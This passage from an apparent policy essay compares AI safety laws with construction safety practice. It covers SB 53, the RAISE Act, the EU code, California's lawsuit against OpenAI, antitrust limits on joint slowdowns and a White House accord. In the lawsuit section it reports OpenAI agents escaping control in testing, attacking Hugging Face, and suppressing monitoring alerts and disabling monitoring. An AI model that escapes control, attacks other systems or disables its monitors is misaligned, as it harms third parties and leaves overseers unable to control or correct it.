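|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Yes | Yes, with published reasons within 30 days of a material change | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Yes | Yes, on similar terms | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU code and AI Act | Yes, if it has signed. Others must show another way of complying with the Act | Yes, with a record of the reasons, sent to the EU's AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

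A company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a European penalty of up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. A state fine of $1 million would hardly affect a decision on whether to delay a major release for a month.

Under all three, a company can still openly withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A company that secretly ignored its framework would violate SB 53, but one that rewrote the framework first would only have to explain why. Builders in Singapore, by contrast, need approval from outside engineers to resume digging after a suspension.

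A duty to follow a published framework also gives companies a reason to publish less. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so breaking the policy doesn't automatically breach SB 53. This lets Anthropic set ambitious goals without risking a fine for missing them, but readers can't assume that the company's best-known promises are legally binding.

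A court would also struggle to enforce a trigger worded so vaguely that the company and its critics read it differently. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this. The two sides disagreed over whether the framework required protections against misaligned behaviour for every model highly capable in cybersecurity, or only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

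### California's suit against OpenAI

The first big test of state enforcement was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not apply to the attack. As enacted, the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Like the strut alarms at Nicoll Highway, the law was set up to detect a different kind of failure from the one that occurred. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote it, called the omission a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but that August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

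The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, therefore turned to older laws. On 16 November he sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers misleading business practices, and under its public-nuisance law. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he makes several allegations:

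- OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, with the usual safeguards deliberately removed.
- For weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.
- It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later.
- It assured the public that it had robust monitoring but "failed to comply with its own internal policies".
- It obstructed the state's investigation by refusing to give details of other incidents.

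OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also points out that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

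The court has not ruled on these claims. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and set up a system for disclosing such behaviour. A company that discloses more incidents than its rivals can look worse than they do, so the number 80 means little without equivalent figures for other developers. The gap between 80 and 27 is harder to explain this way, because both figures are OpenAI's own.

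The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it counted a violation for each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and an order requiring it to change its practices. That order could affect future tests more than a small fine would.

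The claim about misleading statements could make voluntary threshold commitments enforceable even where no AI law requires them. But it has the same drawback as SB 53, because a developer that had promised nothing would be harder to sue for deception. The nuisance claim avoids this problem, since it depends on the danger to the public and not on what the developer said.

A lawsuit is also slow. Bonta sued about four months after the attack, and a final judgment could take years. In the same month, California's motor vehicle department ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways with immediate effect after a series of traffic violations (Lansing, 2026, *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*). The department could act quickly because Waymo already needed its permission to operate. No state agency has similar power over an AI developer's tests.

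### The White House accord

*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic, a comprehensive federal AI bill had not passed Congress when California sued OpenAI. The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments instead. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

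The deadlines are in an awkward order, because companies will choose their auditors a month before anyone has to define an adequate control. Still, an agreement that covers six large companies reduces the disadvantage of being the only careful one. California may help with the quality of the auditors. In September it passed what the governor's office calls the first US standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

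### When slowing down together may be illegal

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, which may prevent AI companies from pausing together even if each would lose too much by pausing alone. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to such an agreement. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

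The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed to slow down. A company can lawfully decide on its own to slow down, even if its rivals then do the same, and public statements in favour of slowing down are weak evidence of an agreement. For this reason, Anthropic's promises about competitors are legally safer than a joint pledge, although a plaintiff might argue that a public offer to match rivals' restraint is an invitation to agree.

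If the companies had made a deal, good intentions might not be enough to defend it in court. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from engineers in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court held that a group of competitors could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

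Companies can share safety research or help write technical standards with much less legal risk, because neither requires them to hold back a product. They may also lobby together for a law that makes everyone wait. Harder cases include a private agreement that no company will train a larger model until all of them have better security. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reports that most antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies which talks are legally safe without also protecting an agreement to raise prices. The guidance would not bind a court hearing a private suit, however, so companies considering a joint delay would still face some risk.

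### Which tools carry over from construction

A contractor who stops digging loses money but keeps the site and the contract, so no rival can finish the basement first. The contract may also cap the damages for finishing late, or allow extra time if the client ordered the stop. If an AI developer stops, however, its rivals can build a similar model and sell it to the same customers, and there is no cap on what the developer can lose.

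Construction companies do compete in a similar way before they win the job. If two contractors bid for a basement and only one includes £300,000 for spare props and monitoring, that bidder will probably lose. A client can prevent this by requiring every bidder to price the same contingency measures, and a code such as Eurocode 7 has a similar effect when it applies to all of them. A law that set the same minimum safeguards for every AI developer above a certain size would likewise let a careful company keep its commitment without being undercut.

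The power to stop work immediately also carries over from engineering to AI, but only if companies need a permit or an agency has clear authority to act. Lawsuits and fines can punish a company that misled people about its safeguards, but they are weaker substitutes because they come after the harm, and no fine could compensate for the catastrophes these thresholds are meant to prevent.

Extra time is harder to carry over to AI, because a regulator can't preserve a developer's competitive position while it takes that time. The nearest equivalent is a legal waiting period for all developers, like the one Amodei has proposed. The government would impose it, so the companies would not need to agree on one themselves.

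Value-engineering clauses transfer least well to AI, because they divide a saving between the parties to a contract, and most of the people who benefit from a safer model have no contract with its developer. A government that buys AI services could copy part of the idea by paying more to developers that pass an outside review, or by guaranteeing that they will not lose the contract over a delay for safety. Either measure would help only in proportion to how much the government buys.

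All these tools are limited because a developer can train a model in one country and sell it in another. Construction rarely has this problem, since a building is subject to the rules of the country where it stands. The EU's rules apply to foreign companies that want European customers, but they have little influence over a developer that doesn't need that market.
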